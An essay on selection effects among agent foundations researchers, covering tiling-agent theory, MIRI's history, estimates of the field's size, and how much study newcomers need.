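# Selection effects in who can pursue agent foundations research

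## What agent foundations is and how selection effects work

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for something to have goals, make decisions, and trust another agent or its own later self. Researchers hope the answers will help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, to act as people would want. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda, states the aim of developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers of later systems would need.

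Very few people do agent foundations research. Entering the field involves long study, scarce jobs, uncertain grants and personal contacts, so those who enter may differ from others who could have done the work equally well.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

Abram Demski's main research program is about when an AI system that can edit its own code would keep a safety-relevant property its makers gave it, such as a willingness to let people shut it down. Tests before release cannot settle this, because the property has to survive every later chance the system has to edit it away. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski frames the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. An agent deciding whether to edit itself is, in effect, deciding whether to trust what it will become if it makes no edit.

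Researchers call the problem "tiling", after the way a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a narrow definition of trust, in which one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance to do so in certain ways. A set of properties tiles if the agent at each moment trusts the agent at every later moment.

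Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff first used formal logic to address the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). An agent that acts only on what it can prove would have to prove that its successor's proofs are sound too. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. So the agent cannot use this method to justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

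Demski and his coauthors swap proof for probability, where this obstacle does not arise. Their simplest result takes only a few lines. Let π be a policy, a complete table of what the agent does in response to each thing it might observe. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite entries in the table. For any policy π of this kind there is another, eff(π), with the same outward behavior and no self-modification in it. (Where π has a robot rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has the robot go through the motions with the iron and afterward act just as the rewired robot would have.) Now assume that expected utility, the agent's own estimate of how well things will go by its lights, depends only on outward behavior. Then

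E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π))

and an agent that picks the best whole policy never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself. It could always do as well by leaving itself alone.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. An agent that fixes its entire table in one calculation has no later self to trust. A realistic agent has to work some things out as it goes, so its earlier self cannot predict its later choices and must rely on general facts about how it makes them. Demski and colleagues prove a further theorem for an agent that chooses one response at a time, but the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes exactly one entry in the table, and that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be before it knows which choice that is. They liken the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. They present all of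 this as mathematical sketches, far from practical advice. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper that replaces the earlier paper's special class of self-modifying actions, which always worked, with a model in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls this an incremental improvement.

The theorems hold whatever the agent values, good or bad. They concern whether a property would last, so someone still has to give the agent a good one.

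### Theory, experiment and the lack of a paradigm

Unlike agent foundations, most alignment research is empirical. Researchers mainly experiment on existing AI models by training them, looking inside them, and watching for misbehavior. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes this outlook. It calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, better monitoring and more faithful pursuit of what users intend, and says that alignment needs more than "one clever idea".

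Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, describes his own days quite differently in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to state and prove theorems. At no point, he writes, has he thought that what he needed next was an experiment. The powerful agents that worry him did not exist when he wrote, he thought it would be far too dangerous to build one in order to look at it, and he did not think the models of the day displayed what he was trying to understand. He has no quarrel with experiments elsewhere in AI safety, where people ask different questions. Demski adds a reason of his own on *Abram Demski*, his page for the MATS mentoring program: observations of intelligent agents generalize poorly, because such agents can undo patterns that otherwise hold up well. (Think of a tax inspection that catches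 cheats every year until the cheats learn the date.)

Agent foundations is one part of theoretical alignment, which is done mainly by mathematics and argument. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey, lists several related agendas. Some researchers try to prove that a given safety process would work in the limit, with enough training time and good enough human data. Others want formal explanations of what a neural network does that are good enough to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behavior. Agent foundations also relies on proof, but it starts from agents in general rather than from trained networks and training methods.

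One reader, an outsider to AI safety, disputed Altair's case for doing without experiments in a reply longer than the essay. The reader argued that people and today's models are both partial agents and can both be studied, so a theory that explains neither gives little reason for confidence about future systems. Another reader responded with a list of ideas that began in thought or mathematics, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The critic answered that such ideas were accepted only after scientists had checked them against observation. The critic thus concedes that concepts can come before experiments, which is much of what Altair needs for his case. But Altair still has to explain how anyone in the field would find out that a concept was wrong. A mathematically gifted person who read the exchange could reasonably agree with either side.

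The dispute is hard to settle partly because the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its problems, its methods or what would count as success. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), the independent researcher John Wentworth explains the term with Thomas Kuhn's account of optics before Newton. Each writer on light felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose experiments freely because no standard set existed, and wrote to answer rival schools as much as to describe nature. By Wentworth's account, a newcomer to alignment is in much the same position, and has to choose a problem, defend the choice, and explain an unfamiliar way of thinking to people who have their own, including potential funders. It is also unclear what a paradigm would look like in agent foundations. In a published dialogue, Altair and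 Elizabeth, his collaborator on a proposed history of chaos theory, start from the thought that the field resembles mathematics more than science, and consider whether a paradigm might be a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. MIRI (2013) argued that any mathematician with the right background can work on a crisply stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI, and reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its posting. From 2017 to 2020, by its own later account, MIRI put its main effort into a different,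 engineering-heavy program. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares described that program, not agent foundations, as having "largely failed". In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of abstract theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, kept its agent foundations team at the same size through 2022 without trying to enlarge it, and turned toward communications and governance in 2023. In its leaders' view, alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). The agent foundations team closed in 2024.

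### The arithmetic of selection

A selection effect is a difference between the people who end up in a field and the people who might have, caused by unequal chances of passing each step, or filter, on the way. Filters include finishing the background reading, winning a first grant, and still being in the field two years later.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a trait in a group are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. Suppose a share p₁ of the people with the trait pass the first filter, and a share q₁ of the people without it. The top of the fraction shrinks by a factor of p₁ and the bottom by q₁, so the odds change by a factor of p₁/q₁. Of those who remain, shares p₂ and q₂ pass the next filter, and so on to the last:

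final odds = initial odds × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ)

In an invented example, a thousand people would like to enter a field, and 200 of them have large savings. These 200 pass the first filter twice as often as the others (60% versus 30%) and the second filter three times as often (30% versus 10%).

| Stage | Savers | Others | Odds | Savers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 20% |
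| After the first filter | 120 | 240 | 0.5 | 33% |
| After the second filter | 36 | 24 | 1.5 | 60% |

A filter affects the field's expected make-up only through the ratio of the groups' pass rates. If one person in a hundred passes, among savers and others alike, the field becomes much smaller but the expected share of savers stays the same. Mild filters can still have a large effect because they compound. If savers pass each of five successive filters 1.5 times as often as others, the ratio of savers to others is multiplied by about 7.6, and savers go from 20% of candidates to roughly 66% of entrants. Probably nobody working at any one of those steps would notice much wrong.

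It is harder to use the formula in reverse, to infer bias in the filters from a field's membership. If 60% of members have savings, the filters might be biased, or 60% of the people who wanted to enter might have had savings. Telling these apart requires data on the candidates as well as the members. Even a measured ratio of 2 does not show that savings caused the difference. People with savings are often older and have often finished more schooling, and either of those might be the cause.

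### Barriers, tests and judgments

Even if the ratio is real and savings are the cause, it is still unclear whether anything has gone wrong, because people can fail to enter a field for quite different reasons.

A barrier keeps out people who are willing and able to do the research, such as someone who could prove good theorems but cannot live for six months without pay. Someone who has the time and money but cannot follow the proofs has failed a fair test of ability. Someone with both the mathematics and the money may judge that the work is not worth doing, or that other work is worth more. That view exists even inside the field. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining him. He stays because he thinks he is unusually suited to theory. A reader who took his advice and went into policy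 would be absent from agent foundations by choice.

In practice, a single filter can mix ability, barriers and judgment. An unpaid three-month trial project tests both ability and savings, and the pass rate alone does not separate them. Offering a salary to the people who dropped out would help distinguish their reasons. Those who accepted and did good work had met a barrier, those who accepted and did poor work had lacked the ability, and those who declined had made a judgment about the work or about their own lives. This test is imperfect because researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field disagree about what good work is. A barrier may also affect a person's judgment, since somebody who sees no prospect of a job has little reason to spend a year finding out whether the research is promising.

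There is a further problem with the evidence, which is that published accounts of entering the field come mostly from people who got in. Wentworth wrote his guide as a 29-year-old who set his own research agenda, lived on grants, and could "attest that it's an awesome job". Demski's account of losing his post at MIRI is a good deal less cheerful, but by January 2026 he could report funding for both 2025 and 2026. Such accounts are good evidence of what the steps are and what they demand, and much weaker evidence of how many people fail at them, because the people who gave up rarely write a guide. Opinions about the value of the research have passed through a filter as well: most people who stay in a field think it worthwhile. (Altair's critic makes a similar complaint about mathematics, where everyone hears of the abstract ideas that later proved useful and nobody hears of the rest.)

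In the invented example, 24 people without large savings entered the field, and each could truthfully write that savings are not necessary. Someone who read only those accounts would not learn that 18% of people with large savings got in, compared with 3% of everyone else.

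## How many people work on agent foundations, and who they are

Agent foundations research probably amounts to between ten and thirty full-time jobs, in a technical AI safety field of several hundred. Nobody keeps a register of the people involved, so any estimate has to start from lists of safety organizations or research agendas that people compiled for other purposes.

### A count by organization

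Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists AI safety organizations and estimates the staff at each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. For each organization, he made what he calls an intuitive guess after looking at its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with it. For companies like Google DeepMind, he relied on their research agendas and publications. He estimated about 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organizations in September 2025, plus about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

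McAleese gives each organization one label, and three active ones are labeled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research, Alex Altair's group (5 FTEs); CORAL, which works on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents (2); and Orthogonal (1). Together they have 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the technical total. The Alignment Research Center, which he files under theoretical safety research, has another 4. Its researchers study trained neural networks, so they belong to theoretical alignment but not really to agent foundations. Including them brings the figure to 12 FTEs, or 2.0%.

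For comparison, the organizations he labels "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside trained models, have 122 FTEs. That total includes all 40 he attributes to Anthropic, because he gives each organization only one label. Goodfire, an interpretability startup founded in 2024, has 29.

Copies of the post give different totals for active FTEs, either 604 or 620. At least part of the difference is because Apart Research was listed twice until a reader pointed it out. The agent foundations entries and the 1.3% figure are the same in both versions.

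### What the count misses

The total is 8, so each missing person matters. One more full-time researcher would raise the total by an eighth, whereas adding one person to the whole technical count would barely change it.

McAleese's table omits Abram Demski, who has worked on outside funding since MIRI's agent foundations team closed, and John Wentworth. The table does include people who work alone, such as Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy at 1 FTE each, so these omissions look more like oversights. McAleese also tried to include only teams that work on safety full time, so an academic who spends a third of the year on decision theory for AI would not be counted. He accepts that people who work on safety part time could add a good deal.

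The one-label rule also obscures some theory work at bigger organizations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Its researchers use causal models to understand agents, which is close to agent foundations and, by some definitions, part of it. McAleese's table counts them among DeepMind's 30 FTEs of "misc technical AI safety research".

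There is probably an error in the other direction as well. Altair commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) that he would put his own group, Dovetail, at 2 FTEs, averaged over the year. In the same comment, he added a fifth name to the group's entry. McAleese's figure of 5 for Dovetail may therefore be a headcount, though the group may also have grown in 2025. If 2 is still right, the three organizations have 5 FTEs between them, or 0.8% of the total.

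Several of McAleese's readers thought his total was too low. One was surprised at how few safety researchers he counted at Anthropic and DeepMind, and another believed DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. A third noticed that his numbers for past years were consistently higher than those in a similar count he had made in 2022. His figure for 2016, for example, had risen from fewer than 50 people to more than 100. This reader thought the numbers rose because McAleese kept discovering people who had been doing safety work for years. If that pattern holds, he must be missing people now, and the reader estimated the present undercount at 50–100%, which would put the true total at roughly 900 to 1,200.

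McAleese replied that he had included more organizations this time, as the reader suspected. But he had also changed how he fills in figures for past years, and the new method raises the old figures even where he has found no one new. Past revisions therefore overstate how many people he tends to miss. He probably still undercounts, though perhaps by less than the reader proposed.

How this changes agent foundations' share depends on who is missing. If none of the missing people work on agent foundations, its 8 FTEs would be between 0.7% and 0.9% of the corrected total. That assumption is hard to believe, because it is easy to name agent foundations researchers who are not in the table.

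### A count by research agenda

The shallow reviews are annual guides to technical AI safety, organized by research agenda rather than employer, so they can include people with no employer. The reviewers used public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. For most agendas, they give a number or range of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

| Agenda | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
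|---|---|---|
| Altair's group (2024); agent foundations (2025) | 2 | no estimate |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility (whether an AI will let people correct it) | 1–10 | 1–10 in each of two entries |
| Tiling agents | no separate entry | 1–10 |
| Understanding optimization | 1–10 | no separate entry |
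| Hierarchical agency (how agents can be parts of larger agents) | 1–10 | no separate entry |
| Alignment Research Center's theory of neural networks | 1–10 | 1–10 |

The 2025 entry called "agent foundations" is one of the few without an estimate. The estimates for the nearest entries in that edition (tiling, natural abstractions, both kinds of corrigibility and the learning-theoretic agenda) add up to between 7 and 43 FTEs. The top of that range cannot be right. Demski is the only person named under tiling, and Jeremy Gillen is the only one named under the second kind of corrigibility, so it would be odd if ten people worked full time on each. The entries also overlap, since Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and corrigibility.

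Even the numbers that look firmer are uncertain. The reviewers put the number of people who train released models to behave well at over 1,000 in 2024 and over 500 "in some sense" in 2025. Presumably they guessed again, since nothing else in the two editions suggests that half of those people left. The reviews also contain plain mistakes. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio reported that the three papers listed for the company had invented titles.

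A more serious problem for agent foundations is that the reviews miss much early-stage work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* leaves out exploratory research, meaning "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". A year later the reviewers tried to include early-stage work, but they say they mostly failed and captured problems that people can already write papers about. That coverage suits a field with experiments to report, but in a pre-paradigmatic field, someone can spend a year trying to work out what the question is, and may well be doing serious research yet appear on neither list.

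The search method is skewed in a similar way. According to the 2025 edition's *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and everything by about 120 known safety researchers. They also went through all the posts on the Alignment Forum, where much agent foundations work appears, along with newsletters, conference pages and a year of Twitter. These searches could all miss a decision theory paper in a philosophy journal. The reviewers warn that leaving a researcher out is not strong evidence against that person's relevance. For example, their agent foundations entry does not include Cole Wyeth among the people it names, although he wrote or co-wrote four of the papers and posts listed there, more than anyone else.

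### A low and a high estimate for late 2026

The names in the 2025 edition are more useful than its ranges, because anyone can check them and count each person once, which gives a total of 21. The nine people under agent foundations are Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Thane Ruthenis, Wyeth, and five from Altair's group (Altair, Alfred Harwood, José Pedro Faustino, and two who appear as Daniel C and Dalcy K). The learning-theoretic agenda adds Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and someone who writes as Diffractor. Natural abstractions adds Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Fernando Rosas, and corrigibility adds Ram Potham, Michael Cohen, Max Harms, Elliott Thornley and Gillen.

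Another eight people are listed under "high-actuation spaces". This group expects later AI to run on quite different machinery from today's, and looks for a way to describe an AI's goals that would still apply after the change. The reviewers cross-reference this work with agent foundations, but whether it belongs to the field is a judgment call. Including these eight brings the total to 29.

Converting a headcount into full-time equivalents (FTEs) requires a guess about how many people work full time. The only direct evidence is Altair's comment, in which five people amounted to 2 FTEs, or 0.4 each. That group was newly formed and may have been unusually part-time, so 0.4 is probably too low for everybody.

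| Estimate | Who is included | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | CORAL (2), Dovetail at Altair's own figure (2), Orthogonal (1), Demski (1) | 6 |
| Middle | The 21 people named above, at 0.4 to 1 FTE each | 8–21 |
| High | All 29, full time, plus half as many again whom the reviewers missed | 44 |

The allowance of one half in the last row is the low end of the range that McAleese's reader suggested for technical safety as a whole. Applying it to the middle row gives about 13 to 32, which is the main reason for preferring 10 to 30 over McAleese's 8. No row includes an allowance for students or people on short fellowships.

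All of this describes late 2025 better than late 2026. Demski has reported funding for 2026, but for the others the estimate assumes that about as many people joined the field during the year as left it. In a field this small, the estimate could easily be off by several people, since one new grant program or one closure would change it by that much.

If McAleese's technical total kept growing at the rate he found, it would be about 750 FTEs by December 2026, and the low estimate would be 0.8% of the field. The high estimate of 44 includes an extra 50% for missing people. Adding the same 50% to the whole field gives about 1,125, so the high estimate is about 4%. Agent foundations therefore probably accounts for between one person in 125 and one in 25, depending as much on where one draws the boundary as on who the people are.

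### Growth

McAleese fits an exponential curve to his data and gets growth of 21% a year in technical safety FTEs from 2010 to 2025. The 2025 shallow review's *Methodology* page also puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, but it gives no calculation, so its figure may not be independent support for his.

The fitted rate depends on assumed early figures. McAleese has only each organization's current staff number, and he uses it for every year since the organization began. His model therefore has 50 people working on technical AI safety in 2010: 10 at MIRI, 10 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and 30 at DeepMind, which started that year. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing this kind of research, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

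Inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it was. Growing from 50 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes 28% a year, while starting from 30 takes 35%. Leaving out groups that have closed has the opposite effect, and those that closed long ago are easy to miss in a list made in 2025. McAleese includes only three closed groups, all of which shut in 2024. Inflation of the early numbers still looks like the bigger problem, so the 21% is probably an underestimate, at least for the last decade.

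His 2022 count instead assumed that each organization starts with one person and adds staff at a steady pace. That seems closer to the truth for most groups, though he notes that it fails for those that grow quickly and then stop. Neither version can recover the actual staffing history, which would require old team pages.

The same method shows a sharp decline in agent foundations' share of technical AI safety. In 2010 the field made up a fifth of the total (MIRI's 10 out of 50). By 2023 it had 18 FTEs out of 522, or 3.4%, and by 2025 it had 8 out of 604. The 2010 figure is meaningless because MIRI did not make agent foundations its focus until 2013. The 2023 figure is also shaky because it includes 5 FTEs at Dovetail, which Altair later put at 2. But even if Dovetail had no FTEs in 2023, the field would have shrunk from 13 to 8 in two years, while technical safety as a whole kept growing.

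The closure of MIRI's team accounts for all of that drop, so it doesn't show a trend. Nor does a drop in jobs mean an equal drop in people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the team in its graveyard of inactive agendas but notes that some of its members continue to work on alignment elsewhere. Demski and Eisenstat, for example, are both on the 2025 list of names.

Outside MIRI, there is little sign of change. The reviewers give the learning-theoretic agenda 3 FTEs in both 2024 and 2025, and both editions list the same five people from Altair's group. Agent foundations has probably stayed about the same size while the field around it has grown quickly, though the evidence is thin. If that continues and the rest of the field grows at 21% a year, agent foundations' share will halve roughly every three and a half years, even if nobody leaves.

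### Age, gender, degrees and country

There is almost no demographic information about agent foundations researchers. Neither McAleese nor the shallow reviewers recorded anyone's age, gender, degrees or country, for agent foundations or any other part of the field, and nobody appears to have published such figures for agent foundations alone. Inferring these details from names would be intrusive. It would also be difficult, because several people appear under an initial or a pseudonym and a name is a poor guide to most of these details.

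A survey of alignment researchers in general would not fill the gap. If agent foundations researchers make up 1.3% of the field, a representative sample of 200 technical safety researchers would include two or three of them. If they make up 4%, it would include eight. The typical respondent would be someone who runs experiments on AI models, which requires different training, so there is no good reason to assume that the survey's averages for age or doctorates apply to agent foundations researchers.

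Someone could instead survey everyone in agent foundations by email in an afternoon. This would be worth doing, but the field is so small that the results would be limited evidence about selection effects. Suppose that a fifth of the people who want to enter the field have large savings, as in the invented example earlier, and that savings don't affect who gets in. A field of 20 people would then contain four people with large savings on average, but by chance the number would be anywhere from one to seven about 96% of the time. So a complete and accurate survey might find that 5% of researchers had large savings, or that 35% did, even if savings had no effect on who got in.

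Only a very strong bias would be detectable in that much noise. Records of everyone who tried to enter the field would be far more informative, if only because more people try than get in.

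## The study needed before useful work

A newcomer to agent foundations needs roughly graduate-level mathematics, some familiarity with a literature published mostly as forum posts, and an opinion about which problems matter. Estimates of how long this takes range from a few months to several years. All of them are judgments, and nobody seems to have measured how long a group of newcomers took.

### The mathematics

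John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) gives the fullest list of subjects. He wrote it for people who want to do research like his, which is theoretical and very technical and borrows models from many other fields. The foundations include programming, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, probability and some microeconomics. He then imagines a degree in alignment that covers causal models, information theory, algorithms, machine learning, game theory, control theory, chaos and statistical mechanics. He adds biology and more economics because organisms and markets are real systems that behave somewhat like agents.

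Wentworth recommends breadth over depth. A first pass through a subject teaches you what kinds of questions you can use it to answer and what to look up later, and each further pass teaches you less. He also suggests keeping ten to twenty hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them, since most courses give little practice in applying ideas from one field to another.

The list comes to about twenty courses, not counting the high-school basics and a few stand-alone books. At eight courses a year, that is two and a half years of full-time study, assuming one course per subject is enough. One course often wasn't enough for Wentworth, who went through three textbooks and four courses on linear algebra and linear systems. One reader objected that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time, and compared it to designing your own doctorate. But Wentworth does not treat the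 list as an entry requirement. He writes that each subject adds to the ideas a person can draw on, and that he studied most of them because he needed them for a problem that interested him.

The mathematics a newcomer needs also depends on the problem. Another reader wanted to add real analysis, abstract algebra, topology and a serious course in logic. Wentworth answered that the first three are the sort of prerequisite he would skip, and that in logic the concepts matter more than the full rigor. This may be right for his own research, but it is riskier advice for someone who wants to work on tiling agents, where the original obstacle was Löb's theorem and a small mistake about what a system can prove about itself invalidates the result. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents requires different preparation again. *Announcement*, by Gergely and Kōshin, offered a 24-hour course over six weeks that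 covered only the early topics leading toward it. Even this course required the proficiency of a university mathematics major, though not the degree.

### The literature, and a view of one's own

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth gives newcomers two reasons to read existing work, which are to find out which approaches have already failed and to learn enough jargon to explain new ideas to the people who use it. Much of the material is on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A good deal of it is nontechnical, because researchers are trying to convey an intuition they cannot yet make precise. He also recommends the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's very long series of essays, and almost calls them required.

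Finding the right posts takes time too. One commenter on Wentworth's later essay *The Field of AI Alignment* thought the core difficulties of alignment had been explained acceptably, but in places so scattered that only people with plenty of time and good taste would find them. The commenter also reported that BlueDot, which runs a standard introductory course in AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module. The self-taught newcomer who wrote *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research* used the alignment articles on the site Arbital, plus whatever mathematics sounded interesting in Wentworth's guide and an older one from MIRI. That seems sensible, but two people who did the same could end up with little shared knowledge.

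Newcomers also do not learn what to work on by reading. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field is to have no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their own work would remove one. Richard Hamming asked chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Wentworth would have newcomers ask themselves similar questions.

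Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the problem for about a decade, partly at MIRI, goes further. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he writes that there is no list of problems for a newcomer to read, because the field never managed to state its important problems well. He recommends some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and "not reading very much more". His concern is deference. People pick up background assumptions from their seniors, build a research career on them, and only years later think to question them. (He accepts that everyone has to defer about most things, at least at first.)

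He recommends a game of building and breaking instead of a reading list. The player proposes a complete design for a useful and safe AI, looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work, and repeats this five or ten times as often as seems natural. He prefers complete designs because someone working on a single component can push the difficulty into another without noticing.

Benson-Tilsen says he offers this advice without evidence. The advice also gives newcomers no syllabus to finish, so they have no obvious way to tell whether their preparation is going well. A reader raised a similar difficulty, that people with the potential to do this kind of work may not know they have it. Benson-Tilsen agreed and had no solution. He had suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He did not know whether this had worked for anyone,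 except perhaps a few who ended up at MIRI, himself included.

### How long it takes

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant in late 2019. In 2021 he guessed that someone with his 2018 background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field could make the same move much faster, perhaps in a few months. But by his own account, his undergraduate coursework looked a lot like a PhD program, and he had been writing about agency before he quit.

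He was less encouraging in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), where he wrote that making any headway on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", a researcher a few years past a doctorate. He had tried to train people without that background and concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study.

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
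| Wentworth's own entry | Broad degree, work as a data scientist | First grant | About a year |
| Wentworth's guess in 2021 | The same, with the goal already settled | Entering the field | A few months |
| Wentworth in 2024 | Typical science or engineering student | Headway on the hardest problems | Years |
| Benson-Tilsen in 2025 | Newcomer on a salary | Finding out whether the person can contribute | 1–4 years |

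These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the few months in Wentworth's 2021 estimate start roughly after the years of study in his 2024 estimate. A typical graduate who heard only the 2021 figure would badly underestimate the total, and a physicist who heard only the 2024 figure might overestimate how much study remained. Benson-Tilsen's range includes time spent on original research as well as preparation. None of the estimates gives the time until someone first produces work that other researchers find useful, which would matter most here.

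### Is the threshold a physics postdoc?

Wentworth based his threshold on experience. Most of the people he talked to seemed to turn away from the hard problems as soon as they saw them, whereas physicists tended to see a way to start. He had in mind the sort of people who attend ILIAD, a theory conference. But people who travel to a theory conference have mostly already found some theory they want to do. A physicist who looked at alignment for a month, saw nowhere to begin and went back to physics would not have been there. One commenter asked whether anyone had given the core problems to physics postdocs to see whether they made progress or just stayed stuck for longer. That would be a much better test, but nobody appears to have run it.

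Wentworth replied to critics that he was thinking less of raw intelligence than of the large amount of applied mathematics that physicists know. Someone who knows enough of it notices that a problem in alignment resembles one from another field, and uses the same tools. He thought people could in principle learn most of this by themselves, although those who try tend to lose motivation. Another commenter doubted that physics trains the right skill at all, arguing that the work requires judging for yourself what makes sense, inventing concepts, and staying confused for years without a publishable result. Someone else found that view appealing but had yet to see promising work from people with those traits who weren't also visibly very clever.

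A doctoral student in physics who worked on field theory joined the same discussion. The student had a record of taking on projects without the background and learning it along the way, and asked how to find out whether they could contribute to alignment. By Wentworth's standard they were nearly qualified, yet they had no concrete research ideas and no clear next step. Some replies recommended a fellowship, and another recommended keeping some distance from the existing field and thinking about minds from scratch. A great deal of mathematics may be necessary, but learning it doesn't provide research questions to work on.

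Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, which he says is consistent with his claim because he means a level of skill, not a credential. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who succeeds without a doctorate can be said to have already had the equivalent of one. A proper test would have to assess people's mathematics before they started. Ryan Kidd of the MATS mentoring program does not believe a PhD is necessary, though he is talking about AI safety as a whole. Kidd has a physics PhD, and he recalls a remark in his first month that he took to mean the degree didn't show he could do the work.

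Published data can help with part of the dispute. Wentworth blamed the shortage of able people on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which in his view bring in fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. A later reviewer of his essay replied that he was wrong about several things anyone could verify, including the technical background of MATS participants. A commenter with access to MATS's figures said that only about 20% of participants over roughly four programs were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest application round, student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants.

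MATS's own publications broadly support the reviewer. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of that program's 63 participants were studying for a degree, including doctorates. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people from the first four programs and found that the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

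MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four successive cohorts, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share apparently fell to 8% in the summer 2026 cohort, but the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the breakdown. The commentary describes a trend toward fewer doctorates, but the four complete cohorts show the opposite. It is probably best to ignore the summer 2026 figures until somebody explains them.

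If Wentworth meant that MATS participants are mostly undergraduates, he was wrong. His complaint about the clubs is harder to check, since a 27-year-old engineer who applied on a friend's recommendation may have first heard of alignment at a student club at 20. The data are weak evidence for or against his threshold, because they record degrees rather than mathematical ability, and Wentworth specifically denies that a doctorate in machine learning gives the same general technical skill as one in physics. They also cover recruits to AI safety in general, and theory was only one of the five tracks that MATS (2026) offered to summer applicants.

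### Serial and parallel research

A year of study delays some kinds of research more than others. Nate Soares, formerly MIRI's executive director, distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, which has to happen in sequence. Observing how existing AI models behave is mostly parallel, because a thousand people can make a thousand observations at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial, because each concept depends on the ones before it. Soares gives general relativity as an example of serial work, and doubts that it could have appeared without someone spending years rebuilding the ideas it rests on.

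In Soares's toy model, alignment needs 25 years of serial work and AI more capable than people is 26 years away. If something brings that AI forward by two years, only 24 years remain for the 25 years of work, and no amount of extra parallel research makes up the difference. Soares was arguing against people who justify speeding up AI by saying it will benefit alignment research, but the same reasoning applies to people who enter the field late.

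Suppose five years remain and each conceptual advance takes one person two years. Someone who needs one year of preparation has time for two advances, while someone who needs four years has one year left and finishes none. An experimentalist who also trained for four years could still run a year of experiments, and other people could use the results. Adding more theorists who finish training late doesn't help much either if they are all waiting for the same idea.

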